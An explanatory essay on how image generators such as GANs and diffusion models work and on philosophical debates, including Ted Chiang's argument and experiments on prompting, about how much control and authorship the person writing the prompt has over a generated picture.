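# Image generators and the human role in making and interpreting pictures

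## How image generators work and where people take part

An image generator is a computer model that produces a new picture from a written request (a prompt), another picture, or both. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are two of the best known, and chatbots such as ChatGPT now include an image generator. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week.

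A small publisher that needs a cover for a novel about a lighthouse keeper can hire an illustrator, who will read much or all of the manuscript, propose a few ideas, draw the one the publisher likes and then revise it. Or someone in the office can type "a stone lighthouse on a rocky coast at dawn, thin mist" into an image generator and have several candidates within minutes. In the second case nobody draws anything, and perhaps nobody reads the book with a picture in mind. The dispute over image generators and human agency (the ability to form an intention and carry it out) centers on questions such as whether the person who typed the request did the illustrator's work, whether the painters and photographers whose lighthouses were used in training did it, or whether part of it was never done. The answers depend on what happens between the request and the picture.

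### GANs, 2014 to 2018

Accounts of image generators usually start with the generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes a picture, either from the training set or from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell real pictures from generated ones more accurately and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator err more often. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. It proves that, with enough capacity, the contest has a single best end point, where the generator's pictures are statistically the same as the training images and the discriminator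 can do no better than output one half every time. Real training falls short of this. If the generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator, it can collapse and produce the same picture from many different random inputs.

People can't request a particular picture from a GAN of this original kind. They choose the training images beforehand and pick from the results afterwards. The Paris collective Obvious made *Edmond de Belamy*, a smudged portrait of a man who never existed, in roughly this way. Nobody specified what the man should look like. Obvious trained a GAN on some 15,000 painted portraits, chose one of its outputs and printed it on canvas, with part of the GAN's training formula in the corner where a painter would sign. Christie's in New York sold the portrait for $432,500 in October 2018.

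### Diffusion models

Within a few years, diffusion models had displaced GANs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out the basic method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) is a convenient marker of when diffusion models overtook GANs.

The idea is that anyone can ruin a picture by adding noise, and that a network can learn to undo the damage a little at a time. In training, the program takes an image, say a photograph of a lighthouse, picks a step *t* at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in the corresponding amount of random speckle: a trace at step 1, almost nothing but speckle at step 1,000. The network receives the mixture and estimates the speckle. With a caption added, the whole training objective fits on one line:

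$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here *ε* is the noise the program added to the clean image *x₀*, and *ε_θ* is the network's estimate of that noise, given the noisy picture *x_t*, the step *t* and the caption *c*. Training lowers the average squared difference between the two. Ho and colleagues worked without captions, so their version has no *c*. The objective doesn't measure whether the picture is beautiful or whether anyone would want it.

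Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. In each round, the network estimates how much of the image is noise, and the program removes a fraction of that estimate and adds back a little fresh randomness. The broad layout settles in the early rounds and the fine detail in the later ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 rounds. *Image Generation Models*, a technical survey by Shirvani (2026), describes later samplers that skip most of the rounds and run 10 to 50 times faster.

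The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which is initialized with a number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a sampler that adds no further randomness produces the same picture again. If only the seed changes, the lighthouse may move to the other side of the cover, under a different sky, because the prompt did not specify its position or the sky. This is why people who use generators so often make several pictures and keep one.

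A text encoder is a network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the diffusion network receives at every step. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (2022) relied on CLIP, a model trained on about 650 million captioned pictures to match text with images. Alibaba's current generator uses a full language model that can also take in pictures, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

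Most systems use guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. During training, the developers occasionally blank out the caption so that the network learns to estimate noise both with and without one. When generating a picture, the network makes both estimates, and the program exaggerates the difference between them by an adjustable amount. Raising this setting makes pictures sharper and more typical of what the prompt names, but Shirvani reports that at high settings the pictures as a group resemble real images less closely.

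Current generators vary this recipe. Most work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which saves a great deal of computation. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from picture to noise instead of the noise itself. The tool that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 was an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence word by word. These differences matter little for what people contribute, because all of these systems learn from captioned pictures and combine a prompt with chance.

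Developers then tune the model to make good pictures, because it has learned from many mediocre ones. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for Alibaba's generator. Human annotators scored pictures from 1 to 5 on qualities such as lighting, texture and whether objects were physically coherent. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these scores, which allowed the annotators' taste to influence pictures they would never see. The generator produced a batch of pictures for one prompt, the reward model scored each, and training made the generator more likely to produce pictures like those that scored above the batch average.

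### From the public generators of 2022 to late 2026

OpenAI presented the first DALL-E in January 2021, but ordinary users got access to image generators in 2022. Midjourney opened in July, Stable Diffusion became available as a free download in August, and on 3 October the subscription service NovelAI launched a generator for anime-style pictures, built on Stable Diffusion. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the arrival of NovelAI's generator on the Japanese art site Pixiv, where generated work spread much further among single illustrations than among comics. They attribute the difference to the generator's use of fresh randomness for each picture, which kept changing details that a comic needs to keep the same in every panel, such as a character's haircut and coat.

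Image generators next drew the attention of people with no interest in the technology on 25 March 2025, through the ChatGPT tool just mentioned. Users discovered that it could redraw a family photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. Kim and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing a million new users within an hour, and Megumi Ishitani, a director on the anime series *One Piece*, who said that such use "treats Ghibli so cheaply". The studio had not officially responded by April. Users supplied the people and the pose in these pictures, while the style came from decades of drawing by artists who had no part in making them.

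The generators of late 2026 suit the publisher's job far better than those of 2022. Lettering used to come out warped (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT just launched Images 2.0, and it finally fixes warped text*), so a designer had to add the title in other software. The Qwen Team's model accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and produces whole posters, slides and comic pages with their text in place. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can also search the web and check its own output, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. OpenAI advertises that its November release keeps characters and products consistent between edits, which would let the publisher put the same lighthouse keeper on the sequel's cover.

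Editing by instruction is probably the larger change. In 2022, a user who disliked one corner of a picture could mask that corner and have the model fill it in again, or generate a new picture and hope it was better. Now the user can describe the change in words. In the post *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes giving the model a line chart and asking it to add a raccoon scientist studying it thoughtfully. The model returned the chart with a raccoon in front of it, chin in hand. It also added glasses, a clipboard, a mug with OpenAI's logo and a stack of three books with legible titles, none of which Willison had asked for.

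Repeated edits used to degrade a picture, because each pass slightly shifted the light or texture and the shifts added up. gen-ai.news' *More Realistic Images More Stable Editing Across 100 Rounds* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that its Seedream 5.5 stays stable for up to 100 rounds. Models still make mistakes on long, exact requests. The Qwen Team wrote in May 2026 that when prompts include several figures and precise spatial relations, models still frequently leave something out or add something nobody requested, though the team reports fewer such failures in its own system.

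### Where people act

People come into this process at eight points.

1. Making the training images. Photographers, painters and illustrators made most of them, for other purposes and usually without payment for this one, hence the lawsuits. Developers then decide which to keep. The Qwen Team run an automatic filter for visually appealing images, and they also mix in some synthetic ones.
2. Captioning. Somebody has to put into words what each training image shows, since a generator can only respond to distinctions that the captions draw. The Qwen Team write templates for different kinds of picture and, as far as their description goes, leave the captions themselves to a model.
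3. Rating. Annotators score pictures, and the reward model generalises from their scores.
4. Prompting. The user types a request, or supplies a photograph or a drawing. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has a Sketch feature that works up a rough drawing into a finished picture, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster editing* (2026).
5. Selecting. The user keeps one result and discards the others, or discards them all and tries again.
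6. Editing. The user changes the picture by hand or by further instructions.
7. Publishing. Someone decides to put the picture in front of other people, under some name, with or without a label saying how it came about.
8. Viewing. Readers look at the cover and make something of it. Users' reactions can also flow back into training: the Qwen Team collect feedback from live use to find failures and correct them in the next version.

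The people at the first three points do their work before the publisher types anything, and they know nothing of the novel. The publisher's employee does the prompting, selecting and editing, but may contribute less to the prompt than it seems. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a separate model that expands the user's text into a complete visual description, which goes to the generator in place of the original. In the Character.ai app, where people chat with fictional characters, most users tap once instead of typing a request, and the software assembles the prompt from their chat, as the company explains in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026).

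### The artist and the interpreter

An illustrator usually does three jobs alone. They conceive the picture by deciding what it should show and how, execute it on paper or screen, and judge whether it works and whether to stop. Workshops and animation studios have long divided these jobs among different people. An image generator does the executing and leaves the person some of the conceiving and most of the judging.

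The division between having an idea, executing it and judging the result is less clear in practice. Illustrators often find the idea while sketching, and they judge each line while they can still draw the next one differently. Someone who selects among generated pictures judges them after they are finished. How much of the execution the machine does also matters. An illustrator may use a generator to fill in a background, while a publisher may use one instead of hiring an illustrator. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction between tools that assist human creativity and tools that substitute for it.

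Interpretation is the separate task of working out what a picture, a text or a subject means. The illustrator does this before drawing. After reading the manuscript, she may conclude that the novel is about waiting, and that the cover should show a laid table with one chair and no lighthouse. The person who types "a stone lighthouse on a rocky coast" has either interpreted the novel differently or skipped this step, which the software does not require.

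Viewers and critics also interpret the finished cover. They can interpret any picture, however it was made, but they often assume a maker when they ask about it. A critic who asks why the lighthouse door is open assumes that somebody chose to open it. The illustrator did choose that, but the open door on the generated cover may have come from the prompt or from the seed, and the critic cannot tell which by looking.

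## How much of the picture the user decides

Someone who types "a stone lighthouse on a rocky coast at dawn, thin mist" into an image generator causes a picture to exist, but controlling the picture takes more than that. In *The contours of control*, the philosopher Shepherd (2013) explains control as a match between what someone intends and what happens, provided the person could repeat the match in slightly different conditions. His example is a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. The batter intended a home run and caused one, but he had very little control because he would probably have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher.

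How much control someone has also depends on how exact the aim is. Shepherd imagines a darts player who aims at the bullseye 100 times, hits it 11 times, and lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. If the publisher's employee just wants a lighthouse at dawn for the book cover, nearly every seed will produce one. But if the employee wants the tower left of center with a single lit window and leaves this out of the prompt, getting both is luck. An employee with nothing in mind may love the result without having controlled it.

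Control over a picture is different from effort and skill. Someone can spend an afternoon generating lighthouses and get no closer to the one they wanted. Skill is an ability the person brings, and it gives them control only if the tool responds to it. A watercolorist's skill with a brush doesn't help when the only input is a text box. Control also doesn't always require skill, since a light switch gives anyone nearly complete control over a lamp.

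### From a one-word prompt to a retrained model

People use image generators in very different ways. Arielli, in *On Vector Agency*, sorts these into five levels, running from the most passive to the most active. Applied to the lighthouse cover, they look like this:

| Level | What the user does | On the cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal prompt | Types a word or short phrase | "lighthouse" |
| 2. Crafted prompt | Describes subject, style and technical details | A paragraph on the tower, the weather and the light |
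| 3. Selection | Generates many candidates and keeps one | Forty dawns, one cover |
| 4. Editing | Regenerates or retouches parts of the picture | Masks a stray gull and generates sky in its place |
| 5. Technical control | Sets the seed and the guidance, adds sketches or poses, or retrains the model | Trains the model on one illustrator's earlier covers |

At every level, Arielli divides agency among the user, the people who made the training images, the developers and chance. He calls this "vector agency" because each pulls the picture in some direction with some strength. If a user requests a garden in the style of Impressionism, Monet's paintings pull the picture towards water lilies and soft light, while Degas's paintings pull it less strongly towards figures in motion. A more specific prompt pulls harder against both. Arielli doesn't measure how much each contributes.

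The levels are also a rough guide to control in Shepherd's sense. Retraining a model on an illustrator's covers lets the user control the style of every later picture, but not where a lighthouse stands in the next one. The levels have also started to overlap. Arielli puts input sketches at the fifth level, among the tools of expert users, but ChatGPT now has a sketch feature for everyone. Telling a generator in words to remove a gull from a picture is both prompting and editing.

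Arielli concludes that creative control shifts rather than simply disappearing. *Co-Creation or Delegation?* (2026), a paper on video generators, describes the same shift with more concern, as artists delegating aesthetic decisions to an algorithm. How much this matters depends on which decisions people delegate and whether the work needs a person to make them.

### Chiang's argument

The science-fiction writer Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay for The New Yorker, argues that it can't. The argument has four steps:

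1. Art results from making a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand of them, and a painting also takes an enormous number, though they are harder to count.
2. A prompt contains few choices. A hundred words make about a hundred.
3. The program therefore has to fill in the rest. It can average what other people chose, which is bland, or imitate one particular artist, which is derivative.
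4. Neither makes interesting art, and the person who typed the prompt can't take credit for choices they didn't make.

Photography is the obvious counterexample to the idea that art needs so many choices, since a photographer doesn't have to decide on every rock below the lighthouse as a painter does. Chiang expects this objection. He suspects that early photography didn't look like an art because nobody could yet see how much there was to choose, and that people then discovered a vast number of things to do with a camera. His evidence is that anyone can see the difference between an amateur's photographs and a professional's. He doubts that text-to-image generators offer similar room for choice, but experiments can check this by giving amateurs and professionals the same generator.

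In *Growing the Image*, Young and Terrone (2024) agree with Chiang that the prompter decides little. A watercolorist can't control exactly how the paint soaks into the paper but does decide what goes where, and even a photographer has fairly fine control over what appears in the frame. Someone using Midjourney has neither kind of control. Young and Terrone compare this person to a gardener, who sows, waits to see what comes up, and prunes. Gardeners have only weak control over their plants, yet some gardens are works of art with a recognizable personal style. Young and Terrone therefore disagree with Chiang about how much control art requires. They also claim that unpredictability is optional in painting but unavoidable with a generator, which is less true now that users can supply a sketch or change one part of a picture and keep the rest.

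Another objection is that some choices matter more than others. On this view, an illustrator who decides to show a laid table with one chair, and no lighthouse, shapes the cover more by that decision than by any thousand brushstrokes. Chiang thinks it's a mistake to treat large-scale choices as the important ones, because the artistry lies in how the large and small choices relate to each other. He doubts that a good thriller would still be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another of the same meaning. But he doesn't mind chance settling large matters, as he explains in a later interview published in Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025). Philip K. Dick tossed coins and consulted the I Ching to decide what happened in *The Man in the High Castle*, and Chiang accepts this because Dick then wrote the novel himself.

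This makes the position clearer but narrower. It fits painting and prose, where the small choices are much of what people value, but is less suited to a collage or to a book cover that most readers will see as a thumbnail.

The step about averages in Chiang's argument is wrong if taken literally. The average of a thousand lighthouse photographs is a gray smear, whereas a diffusion model produces one plausible picture out of a great many, and developers then tune the model towards pictures that annotators scored highly. But the argument would be nearly as strong without the word "average", because other people's pictures and ratings, together with the seed, largely determine whatever the user leaves open.

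Chiang concedes a lot to the remaining objection, that users don't have to stop at one prompt. He imagines a generator that takes tens of thousands of words over many sessions and gives very fine control, like a text-operated Photoshop, and says that its user could deserve to be called an artist. He also discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising repeatedly, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang thinks Miller got the product to do something its makers never intended. Miller could not get comparable results from later versions, and Chiang argues that companies have little reason to build for such users because the products' selling point is that they produce a lot of picture for little work. In the interview with Erickson, he adds that a tool artists could use should have predictable effects and offer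 about as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls.

Longer prompts and editing by instruction have brought the generators of late 2026 somewhat closer to the program Chiang imagined. They are still less predictable than that program, as Willison's raccoon with its unrequested mug showed. But by Chiang's standard, a person who works on one picture for weeks with such a tool may well qualify as an artist. His argument is then a good description of how most people use generators, rather than of every use. Wong (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, a reply published within a week of the essay, which argued that AI art is real but not revolutionary.

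### Counting choices in bits

Chiang counts one choice per word. A finer unit is the bit, used in information theory, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real users.

- **A 40-word prompt:** at most about 480 bits, at 12 bits per word. Twelve bits are enough to pick one word out of 4,096, which is generous, because in ordinary English each word is partly predictable from the ones before it.
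- **Picking one picture out of four:** 2 bits. Four is the number that Midjourney returns by default, as *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI* (2025) describes.
- **Making 624 such picks:** 1,248 bits. The number comes from the copyright case of Jason Allen, whose Midjourney picture won a Colorado State Fair prize in 2022, the episode that opens Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*.
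- **A 200-kilobyte image file:** 1.6 million bits.

The prompt and all 624 picks come to 1,728 bits, or about a thousandth of the file. Even this overstates how much selection contributes, because it assumes that every pick builds on the one before. If the user starts afresh each time and keeps one picture out of 2,496, the choice carries log₂ 2,496, or about 11 bits. Miller kept one image in 5,000, which, leaving aside his revisions, is about 12 bits per exhibited picture, the same as one more word in the prompt.

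These numbers support Chiang's view less than they appear to. Most of the 1.6 million bits record the exact grain of the stone and speckle of the mist, and any reader of the novel would see the same cover if those details were different. A photograph of a real lighthouse fills just as large a file, and the photographer's decisions about where to stand and when to press the shutter would also fall far short of filling it.

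The number of bits in a prompt also doesn't reflect the purpose of the user's choices. Forty words drawn at random from a dictionary carry more information than forty words of sensible description, but they express no intention. The words "no lighthouse" add very few bits and change the whole cover. So the number of bits limits how many different pictures a user could have specified, but control depends on whether the features the user cared about appeared. Researchers can test this by giving people a target and seeing how close they get.

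### Reaching a picture on purpose

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, did this with ten generators, among them DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. They begin by splitting the user's disappointment into two parts:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_S\right)}_{\text{the model can't make it}} + \underbrace{\left(r^*_S - r(h)\right)}_{\text{the user can't reach it}}$$

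Here *r* scores how well a picture serves the user's aim. *r\*_X* is the best score any possible picture could get, *r\*_S* is the best score among the pictures this generator can produce, and *r(h)* is the score of the picture the user ends up with. To isolate how well users can get a generator to make a picture it is able to produce, Vafa and colleagues had each generator make a target picture, showed it to a person, and gave that person five attempts to reproduce it with the same generator. The generator had just made the target, so it was certainly able to produce it.

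People mostly failed to match the target images. Across 554 targets, separate raters would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. Practice barely helped. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Vafa and colleagues then had a language model reword people's first prompts without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of tries, this achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first attempt and their best one. So about half of the improvement that seems to come from steering could come from luck over several attempts.

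The users' descriptions were only part of the problem, because the generator often didn't follow adequate ones. In 54% of cases, raters judged that a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the generator produced from it.

Choosing between pictures worked better than rewording prompts. In a second experiment with 500 people and an older Stable Diffusion model, some participants could not change their prompt after the first picture. In each round they saw two variations and either chose one or kept what they had. When the researchers had trained the system to propose useful variations, the last picture beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large. Each choice carries less than two bits of information, but the choices worked because people can often recognize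 the right picture when they can't describe it.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) attribute more of the result to the user. They had 1,893 people try to copy a photograph or graphic in ten attempts, using either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. People with DALL-E 3 got about 0.19 standard deviations closer. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got only half of this gain. The other half came from people writing differently for DALL-E 3. Their prompts were 24% longer, and they built more on their own earlier attempts. These longer prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, which could not use the extra detail.

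A third group in this experiment also used DALL-E 3 but wasn't told that GPT-4 rewrote their prompts before the generator received them. The rewriting eliminated 58% of the newer model's advantage, because GPT-4 added details or slightly changed the meaning. Some image generators now routinely rewrite prompts, which probably helps a user who only wants an attractive lighthouse, but if the user has a particular lighthouse in mind, the rewriting introduces choices the user didn't make.

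Both experiments used generators from 2024 or earlier, and participants could change the picture only by writing prompts or, in one experiment, by choosing variations. Editing by instruction should narrow the gap, since a user can fix the window without losing the tower, but how much it does so is an open question.

### Artists and laypeople with the same generator

Chiang's test for photography was whether professionals get visibly better results than amateurs. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test for image generators and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 50 professional visual artists, who averaged 22 years in the field, and 49 laypeople with matching levels of education and the same mix of native and non-native English speakers.

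Participants did two tasks with a fast version of Stable Diffusion. In the copying task, they saw a picture and wrote a prompt to reproduce it as closely as possible. In the creative task, they had to get as far from the picture as possible in both content and look, but the prompt had to begin with words the researchers chose, such as "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper". Each task had four pictures. Participants had two minutes to write each prompt, with a limit of 30 words, and then 30 seconds to choose the best of four results.

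The researchers scored the pictures with CLIP, a text-and-image model that turns each picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), and calculated how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning identical. In the copying task, the artists averaged about 0.90 and the laypeople scored 0.03 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.04. In the creative task, where less similarity to the original is better, the artists averaged about 0.82 and the laypeople scored 0.02 higher (0.002 to 0.04). Both differences are statistically significant but small. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3% of the variation in copying scores and 1% in creative scores. Previous experience with AI made no reliable difference, so the artists were probably drawing on what they knew about pictures. For instance, they were more likely to specify a style, and prompts that did so tended to score better.

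The artists' chosen pictures were better than the laypeople's only because the artists' prompts had given them better sets to choose from. When the researchers checked where each choice ranked among its four candidates, artists and laypeople did equally well (p = 0.71). A trained eye could still be useful for selection, but the artists had little to choose between here because the four candidates were usually near-duplicates, with an average similarity above 0.9.

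Eisenmann and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and fed its prompts to the same generator. It copied the images about as well as the artists and better than the laypeople. In the creative task, its pictures differed more from the originals than either group's, by 0.05 compared with the artists and 0.07 compared with the laypeople. People still produced the best single results in both tasks, and GPT-4o's pictures were less varied than the artists'.

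Professionals do get better results, which counts against Chiang's view that a text prompt leaves no room for artistry. But the margin is small, and a language model could match or beat the average professional at writing 30 words. The experiment also has limits. The average participant finished in about 18 minutes, with one generator from 2023 and no way to edit. The artists came from the researchers' own networks, and 22% of them turned down the payment, so they may have tried harder. Distance is also a poor measure of creativity, because a picture can be very far from a Mini Cooper and still be dull.

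Other studies also find that expertise still helps when people use generative AI. *Artly* (2026), a paper about software that gives artists feedback on their drawings, notes that novices often gain more from generative AI than experts do, but that experts often still get better results.

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) used people as judges, which avoids the trouble with distance. They showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists, who imagined what the shapes could become and drew one of their ideas on paper. They gave the same shapes to a Stable Diffusion model that they had adapted to the participants' drawings. Half of the time, the model's prompt included a participant's idea. Then 255 people rated the pictures without knowing where they came from.

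The artists' drawings scored highest. Non-artists' drawings scored 0.42 lower on the combined creativity score, generated pictures with a human idea 0.51 lower, and generated pictures without one 0.97 lower. The difference between the non-artists' drawings and the generated pictures with a human idea was not statistically significant. Adding one idea, a single line in a prompt, closed almost half of the gap between the unaided generator and the artists. This is good evidence for the objection that some choices matter far more than others. The remaining gap is compatible with Chiang's view that the small choices count too, though a newer generator might have closed more of it. GPT-4o's ratings of the same pictures showed no significant overall difference between human and generated ones, which is another reason for caution about using software as a judge.

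Unlike these experiments, *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) measured whether people felt in control. It tested a tool that shows users the model's assumptions before the model makes a picture. The tool marks which objects the user named and which the model inferred, and it asks questions with three to five possible answers, or "You Decide". For the cover, it might ask about the weather, or whether anyone is standing at the door. Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried it for half an hour, with no comparison group, so the results are only suggestive. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average ratings were 3.89 for sense of control, 3.22 for ownership of the work and 2.75 for authorship.

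One participant who had chosen from the options at every step felt no ownership of the final product, and by the end didn't know "if this was what I wanted in the first place". According to Shepherd, control requires an intention that the result can match, and this participant may never have formed such an intention.

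## Who counts as the author of a generated picture

Controlling a picture doesn't make someone its author. A copyist who reproduces a Vermeer stroke by stroke has excellent control, but Vermeer decided what the picture shows and how. Many philosophers of art therefore tie authorship to responsibility for what a work expresses. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Art and Intention* reports that Paisley Livingston defines an author as an agent who intentionally makes an utterance to express or communicate something, and counts works of art as utterances.

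In *Minimal authorship (of sorts)*, Mag Uidhir (2010) adds that a person is always the author of a work *as* something, such as a painting, a poem or a print. Someone is the author of a work as a painting only if their intentions account, in more than a trivial or accidental way, for at least one of the features that make it the painting it is.

Together these suggest a working definition: a picture's author is whoever is responsible, through intentional action, for its expressive features. On the illustrator's cover for the lighthouse novel, those features might include the single chair at the laid table, but probably not the grain of the wood. Several people can share authorship of one picture. Copyright law defines authorship more narrowly.

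A rival definition says that the author is whoever galleries, critics, buyers and readers recognize as the author. *The Distributed Authorship of Art in the Age of AI* (2024) takes a similar view of art itself, arguing that generated pictures may look like art but become art only when an artist, curator or institution presents them as such. But the people who grant recognition can be wrong. In 1937 a leading expert accepted a painting by the forger Han van Meegeren as a Vermeer. If recognition determines authorship, Vermeer was the painting's author until van Meegeren confessed in 1945. It's more natural to say that the expert was mistaken, which is possible only if authorship depends on something besides recognition.

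### Instructions, readymades and workshops

Artists had other people execute their work long before image generators existed. *Can Computers Create Art?* (Hertzmann, 2018) notes that Sol LeWitt wrote his wall drawings as instructions, which people still carry out on new walls after his death. The instructions for one, from 1971, are to place fifty points at random on a wall and connect them all with straight lines. The person drawing decides where the points go, but LeWitt is the author on either definition, because he chose the rule and the work conveys how such a simple rule produces a dense web of lines.

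LeWitt's instruction is about as short as a prompt, so a prompt's shortness can't disqualify its writer as the author. Authorship depends on whether the words determine the features that the work is about. Readers of the novel look at the lighthouse on the cover, and the prompt left most of what they see there open. If the publisher's employee exhibited the prompt next to fifty pictures generated from it, as a piece about what a generator fills in, the employee would be the author of that piece in much the same way that LeWitt is the author of his.

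Marcel Duchamp's *Bottle Rack* (1914) is a manufactured rack for drying bottles that Duchamp presented as sculpture. Using Mag Uidhir's "as", we can say that Duchamp is the author of the work as a readymade sculpture, although he contributed nothing to the rack's shape. Whoever designed the rack is not an author of the sculpture. Similarly, someone who exhibits a generated picture of a lighthouse as a found object could be the author of the exhibit without being the author of the picture.

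Workshop paintings are harder to attribute. According to *The Soul in the Prompt* (2025), masters often left much of the work to students and kept the faces, the hands or the overall composition for themselves. People usually recognize the master alone as the author of such a painting. Under the working definition, a student also has a share in the authorship if he or she made a decision that affects how the figure comes across, such as how a cloak should fall. A student who only filled in the master's drawing has no share. Mag Uidhir applies the same reasoning to Chuck Close's *Self-Portrait* (1995), a silkscreen in 80 colors. Three printers did very demanding work on it, but Close alone had determined the image, the color system and the scale, so the printers' intentions only stood in for his.

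Carrying out a decision can be hard to distinguish from making one. Daniel Druet sculpted many of the wax figures in Maurizio Cattelan's installations between 1999 and 2006 and later claimed to be their author. French courts sided with Cattelan, who had conceived the works, though Arielli points out that Druet had made countless artistic decisions about anatomy, expression and surface. Under the working definition, a sculptor who decides the expression on a face has a good claim to a share of the authorship.

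### The user and the patron

The best argument for counting the user as the author is that authors don't have to execute their works, and the user is the only person involved who wants this particular picture. Hertzmann argued in 2018 that all art algorithms are tools, and that a person conceives the idea for every computer-made work, guides its execution and selects from the results.

The strongest objection is that the user is more like a patron than an artist:

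1. Someone who orders a painting in detail is not its author.
2. Someone who prompts an image generator is like someone who orders a painting.
3. So the person who writes the prompt is not the author of the picture.

The first premise sounds most convincing as "is not its painter", but a person can be a picture's author without physically producing it. Close, for example, didn't print his self-portrait and is still its author. Ordinary patrons are not authors, though, because they leave most of the expressive decisions to the painter. A publisher can order a cover with a lighthouse at dawn and room for the title, but the illustrator will still decide what the picture conveys about the novel.

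The second premise has an apparent gap, since the patron's painter is an author and the model may not be. If patrons lack authorship only because their painters have it, a patron without a painter might be the author. But a picture can have no author. Suppose a patron orders a painting of a storm, the painter never starts, and damp spreads across the canvas in a shape that looks exactly like a storm. The patron has the picture and nobody else is its author, but the patron still isn't the author, because the patron isn't responsible for how it looks.

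A user who types one prompt and accepts the result is comparable to a patron. The blog post *AI Art is Inverted Patronage* supports this comparison by looking at repeated attempts. If a painter makes the same picture twice, the differences come partly from the painter's responses to each stroke, whereas the differences between two generated pictures don't express the "user-patron" at all.

But some users do far more than patrons. Matisse told his assistants how to arrange the cut paper shapes of *The Snail* (1953), and nobody thinks of him as its patron. A user does something similar when they sketch the layout, move the tower and keep changing the light until the picture conveys the right kind of loneliness. The patron argument doesn't show that this user isn't an author, especially if Mag Uidhir is right that one feature may be enough for partial authorship. It probably does show that most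 people who only write prompts aren't authors, since participants in Vafa and colleagues' experiment could rarely get the picture they were aiming for.

### Scruton's argument about photographs

Roger Scruton raised a different doubt, originally about photographers, in the essay *Photography and Representation* (1981). He argued that a photograph doesn't represent its subject in the way a painting does:

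1. A painting represents a subject by expressing a thought about it. Viewers can ask why any detail is as it is, and the answer lies in what the painter intended.
2. A photograph, in its pure form, shows whatever was in front of the camera, because light from it reached the film. The details appear whether or not the photographer noticed them.
3. So a viewer's interest in a pure photograph is really an interest in its subject, and not in a thought that the photograph expresses.

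A photographer can dress a model as Venus, but for Scruton it's the staging that represents Venus, and the photograph merely records the staging.

The point about details applies more strongly to generated pictures. A photographer on the rocks could have noticed a gull before pressing the shutter, but someone who types a prompt cannot notice one until the picture appears. The point about the subject applies less strongly, because no lighthouse stood in front of a camera. *The Distributed Authorship of Art in the Age of AI* notes that generated images break the physical link between a photograph and the thing it shows. A generated picture can therefore show a lighthouse that never existed, as a painting can.

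Losing this link doesn't help the user much, though. A photograph still shows viewers what a real place looked like, even if nobody intended its details. A generated picture with unintended details doesn't record a place or express what someone thought about it, although it may reveal something about the training images.

Defenders of photography can reply that photographers intend more than Scruton allows. They choose the viewpoint, the lens and the moment, and they may keep a frame because it includes a gull they hadn't planned. The same reply strengthens the case for counting users as authors when they examine a generated picture closely and change what they don't want.

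Dawn Wilson, writing as Dawn Phillips in 2009, argued that recording light is not enough to make a picture. Someone still has to turn the recording into a visible image, and she considered the decisions involved part of photography, not a form of painting. Users of image generators who edit their results can make a similar argument about that editing.

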